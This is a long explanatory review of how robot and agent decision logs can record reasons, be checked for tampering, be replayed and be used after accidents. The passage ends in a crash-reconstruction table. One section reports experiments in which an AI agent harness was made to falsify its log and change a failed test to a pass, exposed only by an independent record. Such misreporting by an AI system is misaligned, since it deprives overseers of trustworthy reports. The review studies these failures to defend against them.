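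The counterfactuals need care because the robot calculates risk partly from distance. Moving the pedestrian from 1.5 to 2.0 metres would normally lower the risk as well, so "Would SLOW if distance ≥ 2.0m" could mean that the robot slows down while the risk stays at 0.70, or that it slows down after the risk has fallen with the distance. An engineer would need to know which is meant before testing the claim. If a low battery had also been enough to stop the robot, as in run C above, both counterfactuals would be false unless the software had checked the battery when it generated them.

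### Three scores for a log

Temel proposes three scores for how well a log supports reconstruction. Evidence traceability, calculated for each decision d, is the share of factors behind the decision that have a documented link to a sensor reading:

ET(d) = (factors behind d with a documented link to a sensor reading) / (all factors behind d)

Temporal continuity is the share of a period from t₁ to t₂ that the log covers without gaps:

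TC = 1 − (sum of gaps) / (t₂ − t₁)

Decision reconstructability is 1 if the log contains the action, the alternatives and the rationale, and 0 if any of them is missing:

DR(d) = [action in log] × [alternatives in log] × [rationale in log]

He ran 100 decision cycles in each of five simulated scenarios, from an empty aisle to a forklift on a collision course. He reports scores across the 500 cycles of 98.6 per cent for evidence traceability, 99.0 per cent for temporal continuity and 98.1 per cent for decision reconstructability.

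These scores measure whether the fields are filled, not whether their contents are true. Suppose the laser picked up a hanging sheet of plastic and the software classified it as a pedestrian. The log would link the sheet's reflections to "pedestrian", the pedestrian to a risk of 0.70 and the risk to STOP, and would get full marks on all three scores. An investigator could still discover the sheet by going back to the scan.

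A deeper problem with evidence traceability is that Temel calculates it only from what the robot logged. A factor that influenced the decision but was not logged is missing from both the numerator and the denominator, so the score cannot detect the kind of omission that the causal test is about. In run C, a log without the battery level could score 100 per cent.

The numbers also depend heavily on failure rates that Temel chose. He programmed the simulation to cut off the rationale in 2 per cent of cycles and to fail to produce counterfactuals in 2.5 per cent. The chance of at least one of these failures is 1 − 0.98 × 0.975, or about 4.5 per cent. That is about 22 cycles in 500, and Temel found 23 records that were not fully reconstructable. The rates on a real robot might be ten times higher or lower, and the simulation can't be used to estimate them.

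The reported figures also don't quite fit together. If 23 of 500 records are incomplete, the score should be 95.4 per cent, not 98.1. The higher figure is the average of the five scenario scores, which include 96.6 and 98.2 per cent, but scoring each of a scenario's 100 cycles yes or no can only produce whole percentages. The software probably gave incomplete records partial credit, which the published formula does not allow.

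The other two scores are also inconsistent. Temel attributes the lost 1.4 per cent of evidence traceability to seven cycles. This is possible only if those seven had no traceable factor at all, but the standard deviation would then be 11.7 points, not the 7.0 he reports. An average of 98.6 with a deviation of 7.0 requires at least 18 imperfect cycles. For temporal continuity, the overall 99.0 per cent corresponds to five missing records, but only one of the five scenarios shows a loss, of 1 per cent, which is a single record. The figures should therefore not be cited as the measured reliability of a logging system, though the inconsistencies don't undermine the design of the record, and 95.4 per cent would still be a respectable result.

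Temel's comparison of TRACE with LIME, SHAP and attention is weaker still. These three techniques estimate which parts of an input influenced a neural network's output. He gives them between 20 and 35 per cent for evidence traceability, but he estimated these figures from how the methods are built and did not run them through his scenarios. LIME and SHAP get zero for temporal continuity because they do not keep a log, which they were not designed to do. Engineers could apply either method to inputs that TRACE had stored, so the two approaches are more complementary than the comparison suggests.

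Temel acknowledges that the scores do not show whether investigators would find the reconstructions useful, and that the few incomplete records may include the safety-critical ones. He plans studies with incident investigators and tests on physical robots.

### What it costs to keep everything

TRACE adds about 0.12 milliseconds to each decision in the simulation. At ten decisions a second, the robot has 100 milliseconds for each, so the time is negligible. Storage is the larger expense. Temel estimates 2 to 5 kilobytes per cycle, and the total for a large fleet follows by multiplication:

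| | At 2 KB per cycle | At 5 KB per cycle |
|---|---|---|
| One robot, one hour (36,000 cycles) | 72 MB | 180 MB |
| One robot, one day | 1.73 GB | 4.32 GB |
| 100,000 robots, one day | 173 TB | 432 TB |
| 100,000 robots, six months (183 days) | 31.6 PB | 79.1 PB |

Temel's figure of more than 30 petabytes is the low end of the range. The calculation assumes that every robot works around the clock. Six months of records for a single robot take up 316 to 791 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary drive.

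Compression could greatly reduce the storage needed, because most cycles resemble the one before. Temel projects a compressed total of 2 to 5 petabytes but has not tested the methods at scale. His compression factors would reduce the upper estimate of 79 petabytes to between 3 and 11.

The larger omission is the sensor data. A 5-kilobyte record is too small to contain a camera image, so it can only refer to one. Each camera image in Winfield and colleagues' examples takes up 307,200 bytes, so storing one with every TRACE record would multiply the total size by about 60 to 150. Without the images and scans, the records would refer to files that no longer exist, and an investigator could not find the hanging plastic sheet.

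Temel suggests saving space by keeping full detail for only 24 hours, then keeping complete records of decisions the software flagged and summaries of the rest. But the software can't flag a hazard it didn't detect. If a robot fails to detect a person and passes within a few centimetres of them, the trip goes as planned and the log shows a routine drive down an empty aisle. If the person complains a week later, only the summary is left. A sensible policy would also let people flag a period, and would keep full records for as long as complaints usually take to arrive.

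### Does the law require reasons, or only events?

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow "the automatic recording of events (logs)" over their lifetime, according to the amended text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* page. The logs must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and to monitor the system in use. The article is most specific about remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd, where the log must include the time of use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. The article does not mention reasons, so even these logs need not record why the system matched two faces.

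The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules to 2 December 2027 for listed high-risk uses, such as biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. It also confirms that companies may keep selling a model without meeting the new requirements if they sold at least one unit before the relevant date and the design does not change significantly. Once the rules apply, an organisation using a high-risk system must keep the logs it controls for at least six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page.

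Temel presents TRACE as a way to satisfy Article 12 of the AI Act. That article no longer applies directly to a warehouse robot, because the 2026 amendment moved machinery out of the group of products that the Act itself regulates. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, which must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP, the French occupational-risk organisation, notes in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* that the effect will depend on what those additions contain.

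The European Union's Machinery Regulation goes further than Article 12 in one respect. From 20 January 2027, it will require certain autonomous machines with "self-evolving behaviour or logic" to allow the recording of data on the "safety related decision-making process" of their safety software. The data must remain available for a year. Of these rules, this comes closest to requiring reasons, although the regulation does not define what counts as such data. TRACE's rationale and alternatives would surely qualify, but a manufacturer might argue that the safety software's inputs and outputs are enough.

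The manufacturer keeps these records "exclusively to demonstrate the conformity" of the machine when a national authority makes a reasoned request, so this clause gives an injured worker no access to them. A separate clause requires such machines, where relevant, to tell their operators what they will do and why, but it does not require anyone to store the explanation. The regulation is more helpful on software versions, one of the gaps in TRACE's format, because it requires a log of uploaded safety software for five years after each upload.

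Two technical standards will fill in the details of Article 12. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that the international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft and that the European one, prEN 18229-1, had gone out for comment. The listing for the European draft, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, gives 30 May 2027 as the publication date.

ISO/IEC 24970 concentrates on faults. In *EU AI Act* (2025), the German engineering association VDE summarises an earlier draft as requiring logs to contain error codes, their severity, the failed operation, and any retries, fallbacks and recovery steps. A robot that confidently mistakes a person for a cardboard box produces no error code. The draft also covers routine operation and human interventions, so such a robot would leave some record, but the requirements VDE lists do not include the mistaken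 belief behind its actions.

The European draft defines an event more broadly, as a change of state "of any type", including an expected change that fails to occur. This would cover a change in the robot's belief from "aisle clear" to "pedestrian ahead", as well as an expected brake command that never came. But the draft's examples are changes in sensor values, performance, security and data quality, and the provider uses a risk assessment to decide which events to log. For CEN, traceability means only that the logs allow an authority or the provider to verify that the system was working like the version placed on the market and within its intended purpose. A robot can pass that check and still injure someone if the version on the market already had the flaw. The draft's retention rule is stricter than a fixed period, because where harm could be irreversible, logs must be kept until somebody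 can identify and attribute it. Temel's 24 hours of full detail might not be long enough for that.

UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping in cars, requires a recorder that logs when the automation switches on or off, when it requests a driver takeover and when it begins an emergency manoeuvre. For a takeover request, the recorder must also store a reason from a short list, such as driver unavailability or system failure. These records show who was supposed to be driving, but not how the car classified the object in front of it.

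The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and the court may require that evidence in an easily understandable form. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise.

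The directive does not require anyone to create a log. Manufacturers must disclose only evidence they already have, so a company that logs less has less to disclose, but it may also have less evidence for its own defense. Courts may presume a defect if one is at least likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for the claimant to prove. The manufacturer would then need evidence to rebut that presumption, and a record of why the robot acted could be the best it has.

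## How does an investigator get an answer out of a trace?

An investigator usually needs to explain only a few of the many decisions in a robot's log. If programmers gave the robot explicit beliefs, goals and plans, software can work out an explanation on request. The software uses the trace, which records the robot's beliefs and goals at the time of the decision, and the plan library, which lists the robot's plans and when each applies. The explanation consists of the beliefs and goals that made the chosen plan applicable, plus whatever made the robot prefer it to the alternatives.

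Researchers call such systems BDI agents, for belief, desire and intention. *Debugging is explaining* (Hindriks, 2012) proposed using their structure to answer programmers' why-questions. *Debugging Agent Programs with "Why?" Questions* (Winikoff, 2017) formalized the idea and presented a working prototype.

### Why did the agent reach for a second block?

Winikoff's example is a simulated agent that searches rooms for coloured blocks and delivers them to a drop zone in a set order. It has five plans for its goal, "deliver". The agent runs the first plan whose condition is true, and if that plan fails, it tries the next applicable one.

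| Plan | Condition | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No more blocks are needed | Stop |
| 2 | It knows of a block of the next colour and is not holding that block | Go to the block and pick it up |
| 3 | It is holding a block of the next colour | Take it to the drop zone and put it down |
| 4 | It is holding a block of another colour | Put it down |
| 5 | It knows of a room it has not visited | Go there |

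The required order was red, yellow, blue, and there were two blue blocks, b2 and b3. The agent delivered the red and yellow blocks without trouble and then fetched b3. While holding b3, it went to b2 and tried to pick that up at step 17. This failed because the agent can hold only one block at a time, so it took b3 to the drop zone after all.

The programmer first asks why the agent tried to pick up a block at step 17. The software replies that the agent had taken up the goal "deliver" at step 15, when plan 2's condition was true: b2 was blue, blue was the next colour, and the agent was not holding b2. Plan 1's condition was false because there was still a block to deliver. The previous step of plan 2, going to b2, had also succeeded. The general rule for a step S is

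why(S) = the agent took up the goal ∧ the plan's condition held ∧ every earlier plan was inapplicable or had failed ∧ every earlier step of the plan had succeeded

where ∧ means "and". Winikoff's principle is that an explanation should identify an earlier point at which a different turn of events would have prevented the step. The software reports the nearest such points, and the programmer can ask "why?" again about any of them.

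Next, the programmer asks why the agent did not go to the drop zone. The software replies that the agent did go there, at step 18. Plan 3 must therefore have been available. Its condition was already true at step 15, but plan 2's condition was also true, and plan 2 comes earlier in the list. Further questions about plan 2 show that "not holding b2" had been true since the start of the run. That belief was correct, so the fault was in plan 2, which checks whether the agent is holding the block it is about to fetch when it should check whether the agent is holding any block. The mistake shows only when the agent knows of two blocks of the right colour, so it did no harm with red and yellow.

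A log of beliefs and actions would not have answered either question without the program. At step 15 the agent had beliefs about its position, the rooms it had visited, the blocks it had delivered and the block it was holding, but the log does not show which three beliefs plan 2 checked. A plan that did not check whether the agent was holding a block could have left the same entries at this point. The why-not question is even harder, because a plan that the agent passes over leaves no action in the log. Ancona and colleagues likewise treat the plan library as a second input to any explanation. The need for the program is one more reason to log the software version.

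*AgentSpeaX* (Winikoff, Daoui and colleagues, 2026) attaches a time to every part of the answer, which extends the method to agents that repeat the same goals and actions. The researchers tested it on a version of the garbage-collecting robot r1. To explain why r1 picked up garbage at time 2, their software lists the beliefs that there was garbage at time 2 and none at time 1. Without the times, these beliefs would seem to contradict each other. If several plans are applicable and the agent prefers one, the answer includes that preference. The researchers still translate the robot's log into the software's format by hand.

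### Stepping backwards through a run

Answers like these require the agent's beliefs at every past step, and saving them all in full is expensive. Koeman, Hindriks and Jonker (2017), in *Omniscient Debugging for Cognitive Agent Programs*, save only the changes. Their debugger records every new perception and message, every belief or goal that the agent adds or drops, and the line of code responsible. It can then rebuild any earlier state by undoing the changes one at a time. They measured the cost on four agents playing a fast-moving computer game:

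| What the debugger saves | Decision cycles per minute, all four agents | Storage per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3,256 | None |
| Every change, with its line of code | 2,937 | 21 MB |
| The complete state every time | 316 | 1,560 MB |

Saving the changes slowed the agents by about 10 per cent. Earlier debuggers of this kind, built for general-purpose languages such as Java, slowed programs by factors of 2 to 300. The slowdown is smaller for BDI agents because they make relatively few high-level changes, while a Java debugger has to follow every variable.

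The programmer sees the run as a table with a row for each kind of belief, goal or action and a column for each step. Clicking a cell takes the agent back to that step. The programmer can also search the run, for example for every moment when the agent wanted to hold a block and believed it was standing next to that block.

Recording might change how an agent behaves, so the researchers tested this on programs written by first-year students, 84 with a single agent and 42 with three agents each. Over almost 23,000 runs, they counted how many repetitions it took to reproduce every known failure. The single-agent programs failed in the same way every time. The three-agent programs needed 11 runs on average, and a few needed as many as 300, even after the researchers excluded some extreme cases. These numbers did not differ significantly with recording on or off. An investigator who relied on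 rerunning a multi-agent system could therefore wait a long time to see a failure that the recording already contains.

### The "Why did you do that?" button

Recordings of this kind are too detailed for most people. In one tutorial example, seven log entries cover a robot adding one goal, to hold a piece of rubble. *The “Why did you do that?” Button* (Koeman, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) presents a prototype that turns such a log into short answers for people who use robots but do not program them.

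The prototype works with agents written in the Gwendolen language. It records when the agent starts or resumes an activity, which plan conditions the agent finds to be true, which plan it selects, and each action and change of belief or goal. Agents can switch between activities, so each activity has a number. The software uses this number to connect an action to the plan it came from, even if the agent did something else in between.

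The software shortens the answer by stopping, by default, at the reason for selecting the plan or starting the activity. The user can click on a belief to find out where it came from. The software also leaves out the fact that earlier steps of the plan succeeded, because the developers thought users would not consider this part of an explanation. A dictionary written for each application replaces code with phrases, so "enactRoute(route2, t2)" becomes "enact route2 with target t2".

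These cuts are sensible for explaining why a robot turned left, but they are riskier after an accident. The answer gives the condition of the plan that the agent chose and omits the earlier plans whose conditions were false. If a robot hit someone because a faulty belief ruled out its braking plan, the button's explanation would cover only the plan the robot followed. The prototype also cannot answer why-not questions, and an investigator is likely to ask first why the robot didn't brake.

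Koeman and colleagues tested the software only lightly, on tutorial programs and on a prototype that chooses a route for an unmanned aircraft between the legs of an oil rig. They showed sample explanations to the developers of the aircraft software, who said operators would find them useful, but no operators took part.

### Searching a shared graph

An incident may involve several robots and people, and the evidence may be spread over separate logs. *Semantic Ethical Glass Box* (SEGB) describes software that joins these logs into one searchable graph. Each robot sends its records as RDF, a web standard that breaks information into statements of the form "subject, relation, object". The statements use shared names for people, robots, messages and activities, so a search can cross from one robot's log to another's, much as NEEM queries can cross between recordings.

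In SEGB's example, a person tells a robot, "I am worried about tomorrow's exam." One component records the words, another classifies the emotion as anxiety, and the robot gives a calming reply. The graph links the speaker, the words, the emotion model, its label and the reply. If the reply had been unsuitable, an auditor could trace it back to the anxiety label and the model that assigned it.

SEGB only converts facts that the robot's software already has, so the links are only as reliable as the programmers' logging. If the robot gave the same calming reply to everyone, a logged link from "anxiety" to the reply would misstate why the robot gave it. The example illustrates a design, and SEGB gives no figures on how well auditors do with it.

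Aryan and Ekaputra (2026), in *Semantic Provenance and Policy-Aware Explanations for Agentic Coding Systems*, apply the same idea to a software agent that repairs code. Their agent follows a fixed flowchart of tasks and logs each action with its time, tool, result and the files it used. If a safety policy blocks an action, the log includes the policy and the reason. A sample log shows the agent running tests and then trying a command that the software blocks under the rule "no network commands". Prepared searches cover three questions:

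| Question | What the search returns | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Why? | The actions in order, each linked to the one before | Whether the earlier action caused the later one |
| Why not? | Blocked actions, with the reason for each | Actions the agent never attempted |
| What did this affect? | Other actions that used the same file | Effects that passed through a different file |

The "why not" search is much narrower than Winikoff's. It can explain why the agent did not download a file if the agent tried to and a policy stopped it. If the agent never tried, the search returns nothing.

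Aryan and Ekaputra set out to learn how accurately these searches reconstruct an agent's decisions and whether they help developers more than text logs do. So far they have measured only speed, so the argument for using the graph instead of an ordinary log is still based on its design. The agent repaired one small Python project 15 times, five under each of three retry settings, and succeeded every time. Over 50 repetitions, the median search took 13 milliseconds for "why" questions and 31 for "why not" questions. To measure accuracy, they plan to compare the search results with traces that people have labelled. They also plan to have developers diagnose failures both from text logs and from the new explanations.

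### Are the answers too long, or too selective?

A complete answer may be too long to use. The published excerpt of the answer about r1 has eight entries for a single action by a tutorial robot. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) tests a way to shorten such answers. The questioner names an alternative, and the software keeps only the factors that explain why the agent did what it did instead of the alternative.

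In one example, an agent uses its own staff card to get coffee from the kitchen. The full answer to "why did you get your own card?" has six factors, including that Ann, a colleague whose office was another source of coffee, was absent. The answer to the contrastive question, "why your own card and not a colleague's?", has two factors, that the agent's own card was available and that the agent preferred to use it. Winikoff also compared full and contrastive answers on 1,000 randomly generated sets of goals and plans. Once the full answer had more than about ten factors, the median length of the contrastive answer stayed roughly constant.

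Winikoff then ran an online study that drew 161 responses, and kept 104 after removing inattentive and inconsistent participants. Participants read three scenarios about a pancake-making robot and three about a search-and-rescue drone, with full explanations, contrastive explanations or none. Median trust on a five-point scale was higher with contrastive explanations than with full ones, at 3.5 versus 3.0 for the robot and 3.67 versus 3.17 for the drone. Neither kind produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two scenarios, people who read the full explanation were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who read none.

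These results matter less to an investigator than to a company that wants people to accept its robots. The systems behaved properly in every scenario, so the study could not show whether explanations help people notice a fault. After an accident, an explanation that lowers confidence in a faulty robot is useful. The wording of the explanations may also have added to the doubts. In one of the two scenarios, the drone had accepted a request to guide a rescuer, but its full explanation included "I have not received any new requests", which some readers may have taken for an error.

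The study also shows that a short answer can omit an important fact. When the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula, the software compared this with tossing the pancake, so its contrastive explanation was "I did this because I have a spatula". This left out that the first side was ready, and participants preferred the full explanation. Winikoff suggests letting users name the alternative. For an audit, the full set of factors should also stay on record, since the next investigator may want to compare the action with a different alternative.

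Two older results are closer to an investigator's work. Winikoff cites research on autonomous vehicles by Omeiza and colleagues, in which contrastive explanations did not improve people's understanding but made them significantly better at assigning accountability for a collision or near miss. The other result concerns Whyline, Ko and Myers's tool for ordinary programming, which answers "why did" and "why didn't" questions about a program's output. Winikoff's 2017 paper reports that Whyline cut debugging time by a factor of eight in the teaching language Alice, and that novices using it for Java were about twice as fast as more experienced programmers without it. Winikoff expected similar gains for BDI agents but left the test to future work, and Koeman, Hindriks and Jonker did the same with the test of their debugger.

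## How can an investigator tell that the record is intact and replay it?

Any explanation drawn from a trace is only as good as the entries in it, so an investigator has to check the record before relying on it. Four properties matter, and any one of them can fail while the other three hold:

| Property | Meaning | How it could fail for the warehouse robot |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Every event the log should cover has an entry | The robot brakes twice but logs one stop |
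| Unaltered | The entries are still as the system wrote them | Someone later changes a distance from 1.5 to 2.5 metres |
| True when written | Each entry matches what the system did or believed at the time | The robot stops for a low battery but logs a pedestrian |
| Replayable | Anyone can rebuild the same sequence of states from the entries | The log contains every change of belief but not the beliefs the robot started with |

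An entry is "true when written" if it accurately records the robot's interpretation at the time, even if that interpretation was wrong. If the robot misclassifies a hanging plastic sheet as a pedestrian, the entry "pedestrian" is still true in this sense.

### Rebuilding a belief state

*Traceable World State* (Li, 2026) presents a log format, TWS, that lets an investigator replay a robot's beliefs and detect later alterations to the log. A "snapshot" contains everything the robot takes to be true at one moment: entities such as a bottle, relations such as "the bottle is on the countertop", and the timestamped observations that support them. It also has a world identifier and a revision number.

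Only an update can change the snapshot. An update adds, replaces or removes one entity or relation, and names the revision it applies to. If S_r is the snapshot at revision r and u is the update, then

S_{r+1} = F(S_r, u), provided that u.world = S_r.world and u.base_revision = r

F is a fixed procedure, so the same starting snapshot and the same updates always produce the same result.

The software first checks that the update has the required fields, with values of the right type and range. It then checks the two conditions in the formula, which reject updates meant for another world or based on an outdated snapshot. Finally, it checks that no two entities share an identifier, that no relation points to a missing entity, and that no entity is removed while a relation still refers to it. An update that fails any check leaves the snapshot unchanged.

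Li tried the format on a task from BEHAVIOR-1K, a public collection of simulated household chores. The task is to move eight food items from a countertop into a cabinet. For each item, one update removes the relation "on top of the countertop" and another adds "inside the cabinet", so 16 updates lead from revision 0 to revision 16. An investigator can stop the replay at any revision to see the beliefs at that point. Li suggests that a planner could log the revision it used, which would link each decision to the beliefs behind it.

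The same example shows that a log can be replayable even if the events it records never happened. The replay ends with all eight items in the cabinet, but Li wrote the updates from the task's definition without running the physics simulator, so no robot moved any food, even virtually.

### A chain of three entries

To make alterations detectable, TWS gives each entry a fingerprint, or hash, which is a short code computed from the entry's contents by a standard procedure called SHA-256. The fingerprint of entry i is

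h_i = SHA256(C(v_i, i, h_{i−1}, u_i))

where v_i is the format version, i the entry's position, h_{i−1} the previous entry's fingerprint and u_i the update. C writes these items out in one fixed way, because even an extra space would change the fingerprint completely.

Real fingerprints have 64 characters, but a made-up rule with small numbers works the same way. Suppose each entry contains a pedestrian's distance in centimetres, and its fingerprint is the last three digits of 7 × (previous fingerprint) + distance. For the first entry, the previous fingerprint is zero. A forger wants to change the second distance from 150 to 250.

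| Entry | Original distance | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint recomputed after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Second | 150 | 950 | 050 |
| Third | 90 | 740 | 440 |

If the forger changes only the distance, the second entry fails the check, because its recorded fingerprint is still 950 but its contents now give 050. If the forger corrects that fingerprint, the third entry fails, because its fingerprint, 740, was calculated from 950. If the forger also rewrites the third fingerprint, the chain is consistent again, and only a copy of the original 740 kept out of the forger's reach, called a "checkpoint", can reveal the change. A forger who can rewrite the whole log and every checkpoint goes undetected.

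Under the toy rule, changing 150 to 1,150 would go undetected because the fingerprint would still be 950. With SHA-256, it should be practically impossible to find a different entry with the same fingerprint.

A chain also doesn't reveal whether entries have been deleted from its end. If someone deletes the last of three entries, the first two still form a valid chain. The last entries before a collision are often the most important, and an investigator could not tell from the log alone whether a power cut or a person had removed them. A trusted copy of the last fingerprint, or of the number of entries, would show that something was missing.

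### What did the tests show?

Li tested TWS on 103 public simulated runs of the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, and logged 50 evenly spaced frames from each. Replay reproduced the final state exactly in all 103 runs. An ordinary log of the same updates also contained the final state every time, so the test confirms that replay works but not that it recovers anything an ordinary log would lose. The runs lasted about 15 seconds on average, so the logged frames were roughly 0.3 seconds apart. If the robot lost and regained its grip between two frames, replay would still reproduce the final state exactly but would not show the slip.

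Li then damaged each log in four ways: changing an entry, deleting one from the middle, swapping two neighbouring entries and duplicating one. TWS detected all 412 corruptions. The ordinary log detected none, but its software checked only that each line was readable. A hash chain should catch all four by design, so the result mainly shows that Li implemented it correctly. Li did not test removing entries from the end of a log.

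TWS needed 1.72 per cent more storage than the ordinary log, or about 220 bytes per entry. The percentage was small because each entry was about 13 kilobytes. The same 220 bytes would make up about a third of each 634-byte entry in Li's speed test.

Writing speed is a more serious problem. Appending 500 updates one at a time took 51.9 seconds, because the software rechecks the entire chain before each addition. A robot that produced ten updates a second would reach 500 in 50 seconds, so the recorder would already be behind. Li proposes software that keeps track of which entries it has verified, or that adds entries in batches. Checking 500 entries took only 0.14 seconds, and replaying them took 0.44 seconds.

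The experiments did not use a physical robot or measure perception accuracy or performance in live control. When Li wrote the paper, the code was private and lacked the scripts for these experiments, so outsiders could not repeat them.

### Replaying a belief is not re-running a decision

During replay, TWS reapplies the stored updates. If one of them added a pedestrian, the pedestrian reappears, but no software reprocesses the camera image or chooses an action. The investigator can therefore learn which beliefs were available to the planner, but not whether the planner would make the same choice again.

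Replaying an incident means feeding the recorded inputs through the robot's software, but even unchanged software may behave differently the second time. *One Behavior, Out of Order* (Huang, Khodabandeloo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a detector searches camera images for objects and a planner issues a command every 20 milliseconds from the latest result. In one run, the detector's timing varies slightly, so the planner's command at 40 milliseconds depends on image 2 instead of image 3. If a pedestrian first appeared in image 3, the robot might brake later than it otherwise would. *Deterministic Execution of ROS 2 Applications via Lingua Franca* (2026) traces such differences to ROS 2 tying its scheduling to physical time, which makes the order in which components run depend on when messages arrive.

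Huang and colleagues solve this in simulation by making every component read its inputs and write its outputs at fixed times, however long the computation takes. If each component is deterministic, the same inputs then always produce the same behaviour. However, this can't recover the timing of an accident on a robot that ran without the scheme. The simulation might use image 3 where the robot used image 2, so the log needs to identify the image behind each command.

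Preserving the software also helps. Alt and colleagues package the robot's programs, with exact library versions, in downloadable containers so that other researchers can run the same code in simulation. A container alone does not keep message timing the same between runs, and neural networks make re-running harder still.

### An intact log can still be false

A hash chain protects entries only after the system has written them. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with language-model agents. A program called a harness passes messages between the model and its tools, and usually writes the only log. The researchers made one harness omit the model's reply from its log in 14 runs and add a sentence the model never wrote in another 14. The harness's hash chain verified every time, but a second log kept outside the harness exposed all 28 falsifications.

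Logs can also be incomplete without intent to deceive. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts one tool call per turn. If the model sends three, the harness rejects the reply and logs neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 logs were missing calls for this or a similar reason.

Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that records cannot establish that an agent obeyed a rule if it could have broken the rule and left the same records. This general limit follows the logic of the diagnosability test. In a constructed example, a signed log passes every check and lists three emails, but the mail gateway's log lists four. One authenticated record of a robot in a closed aisle would disprove the claim that it never went there. To support the claim, an investigator needs independent evidence that would have revealed any such visit.

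The second recorder must capture what happened as well as the messages between components. In another of Dai and colleagues' experiments, the harness changed a failed test result to a pass before showing it to the model, so the outside record of the model's messages contained the same false result. A separate record of how the test program exited exposed the change in all 11 affected runs.

On a robot, a second recorder can store the sensor signals and motor movements. Beliefs are harder to check independently because they arise inside the robot's software. If the detector sends "pedestrian" to the planner as a message, the second recorder can copy it. But if one program both detects the pedestrian and chooses the action, the investigator may have only that program's own record of its beliefs.

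### Protecting the recorder

The ethical black box's one-way data flow keeps the recorder from disturbing the robot. The draft by Winfield and colleagues allows the recorder to be either a module beside the robot's control software or a separate process connected over a network. A separate process is safer because it can keep recording if the controller crashes. *Deploying Robots in Everyday Environments* (2022) proposes an independent device with its own power supply, which could keep working if a collision cut the robot's power.

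Separation does not protect the stored file from editing. The draft specification for the ethical black box gives each record a non-cryptographic checksum. This can reveal accidental damage, but anyone who edits a record can calculate a matching checksum.

Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, offer stronger protection for entries written before an attack. The machine authenticates each entry with a secret key, derives the next key from it by a calculation that nobody can reverse, and destroys the old one. An attacker who takes over the machine finds only the current key, so they can't forge earlier entries. The forger in the three-entry example succeeded because recomputing the fingerprints required no secret. A trusted machine knows the first key, so it can derive the rest and check the log. Schneier and Kelsey stress that no such method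 can protect entries written after the takeover or physically prevent deletion.

*Black Block Recorder* (White, Caiazza and colleagues, 2019) considers that a robot's manufacturer might help alter the log after an accident. The recorder runs in a protected area of the robot's computer and publishes signed fingerprints of the log to a ledger that several organisations maintain. A small TurtleBot3 robot produces about 1.4 megabytes of log per second. Publishing one fingerprint per channel per second takes about 110 kilobits per second, or 1 per cent of that. Publishing fingerprints less often uses less bandwidth, but an investigator can then locate an alteration less precisely, and a longer stretch at the end of the log is unprotected.

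An intact record is also useless to people who cannot get it. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* that Tesla said it did not have key data from a fatal 2019 crash involving its Autopilot. A hacker working with the plaintiffs found the data on a chip from the car, and Tesla later said in court that the data had been on its servers all along. PC Gamer's *Tesla claimed to have lost key evidence in wrongful death suit* adds that cars at the time routinely uploaded crash data to Tesla and then marked their own copies for deletion.

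Recorders with little memory destroy evidence by continuing to run. In July 2017, an Air Canada jet approaching San Francisco lined up with a taxiway and flew over two aircraft waiting there. Its cockpit voice recorder kept only two hours of sound and overwrote the crew's conversation before airline officials learned how serious the event was. The US aviation regulator, FAA (2026), cites 14 overwritten recordings from 2003 to 2018 and at least 14 investigations since then that were hampered by overwriting. Its new rule requires 25 hours of sound on newly built aircraft, which adds at most about $5,209 to the cost of each recorder. The ethical black box also overwrites its oldest records, so how far back they go depends on each device's storage capacity.

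### Bystanders in the log

Longer recordings also capture more people. Winfield and colleagues' format has optional fields for camera images, sound clips and transcribed speech, and Alt and colleagues' traces include colour and depth images. Someone who walks past a warehouse robot has not agreed to be recorded. The entry "pedestrian at 1.5 m" doesn't identify anyone, but an investigator may need the image to check whether the robot mistook a plastic sheet for a pedestrian.

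*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a recorder for software agents that keeps sensitive content out of the hash chain. The chain holds only fingerprints and basic details such as the time. The recorder encrypts the full content of each event with a separate key. An auditor investigating three events out of a thousand receives three keys and can use the fingerprints to confirm that nobody has altered the decrypted content. However, the operator has to cooperate, and anyone who obtains the key for a whole batch can read every event in it.

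The same arrangement could let an operator maintain a hash chain and still meet a duty to delete personal data. The operator could erase a bystander's image when the retention period ended but keep its fingerprint. The chain would still pass verification, although nobody could check the image any more.

A second recorder creates another copy of people's data, so Zhao and colleagues recommend that it keep only the fields needed to check a given claim. For example, checking whether a robot stayed out of a closed aisle requires the robot's position but no video.

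## What have recorded beliefs revealed after real and staged accidents?

In March 2018, a self-driving test car controlled by Uber's software killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Starting 5.6 seconds before the impact, the software logged how it classified her and where it predicted she would go. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used this record to reconstruct the crash.

The woman was 49 and was pushing a bicycle across the road at night, away from any crosswalk, from the car's left to its right. The car was a modified Volvo XC90 travelling at about 44 mph in the right-hand lane, with an Uber employee in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this timeline:

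| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Radar detects her |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, detects her as a new object |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | Label changes |
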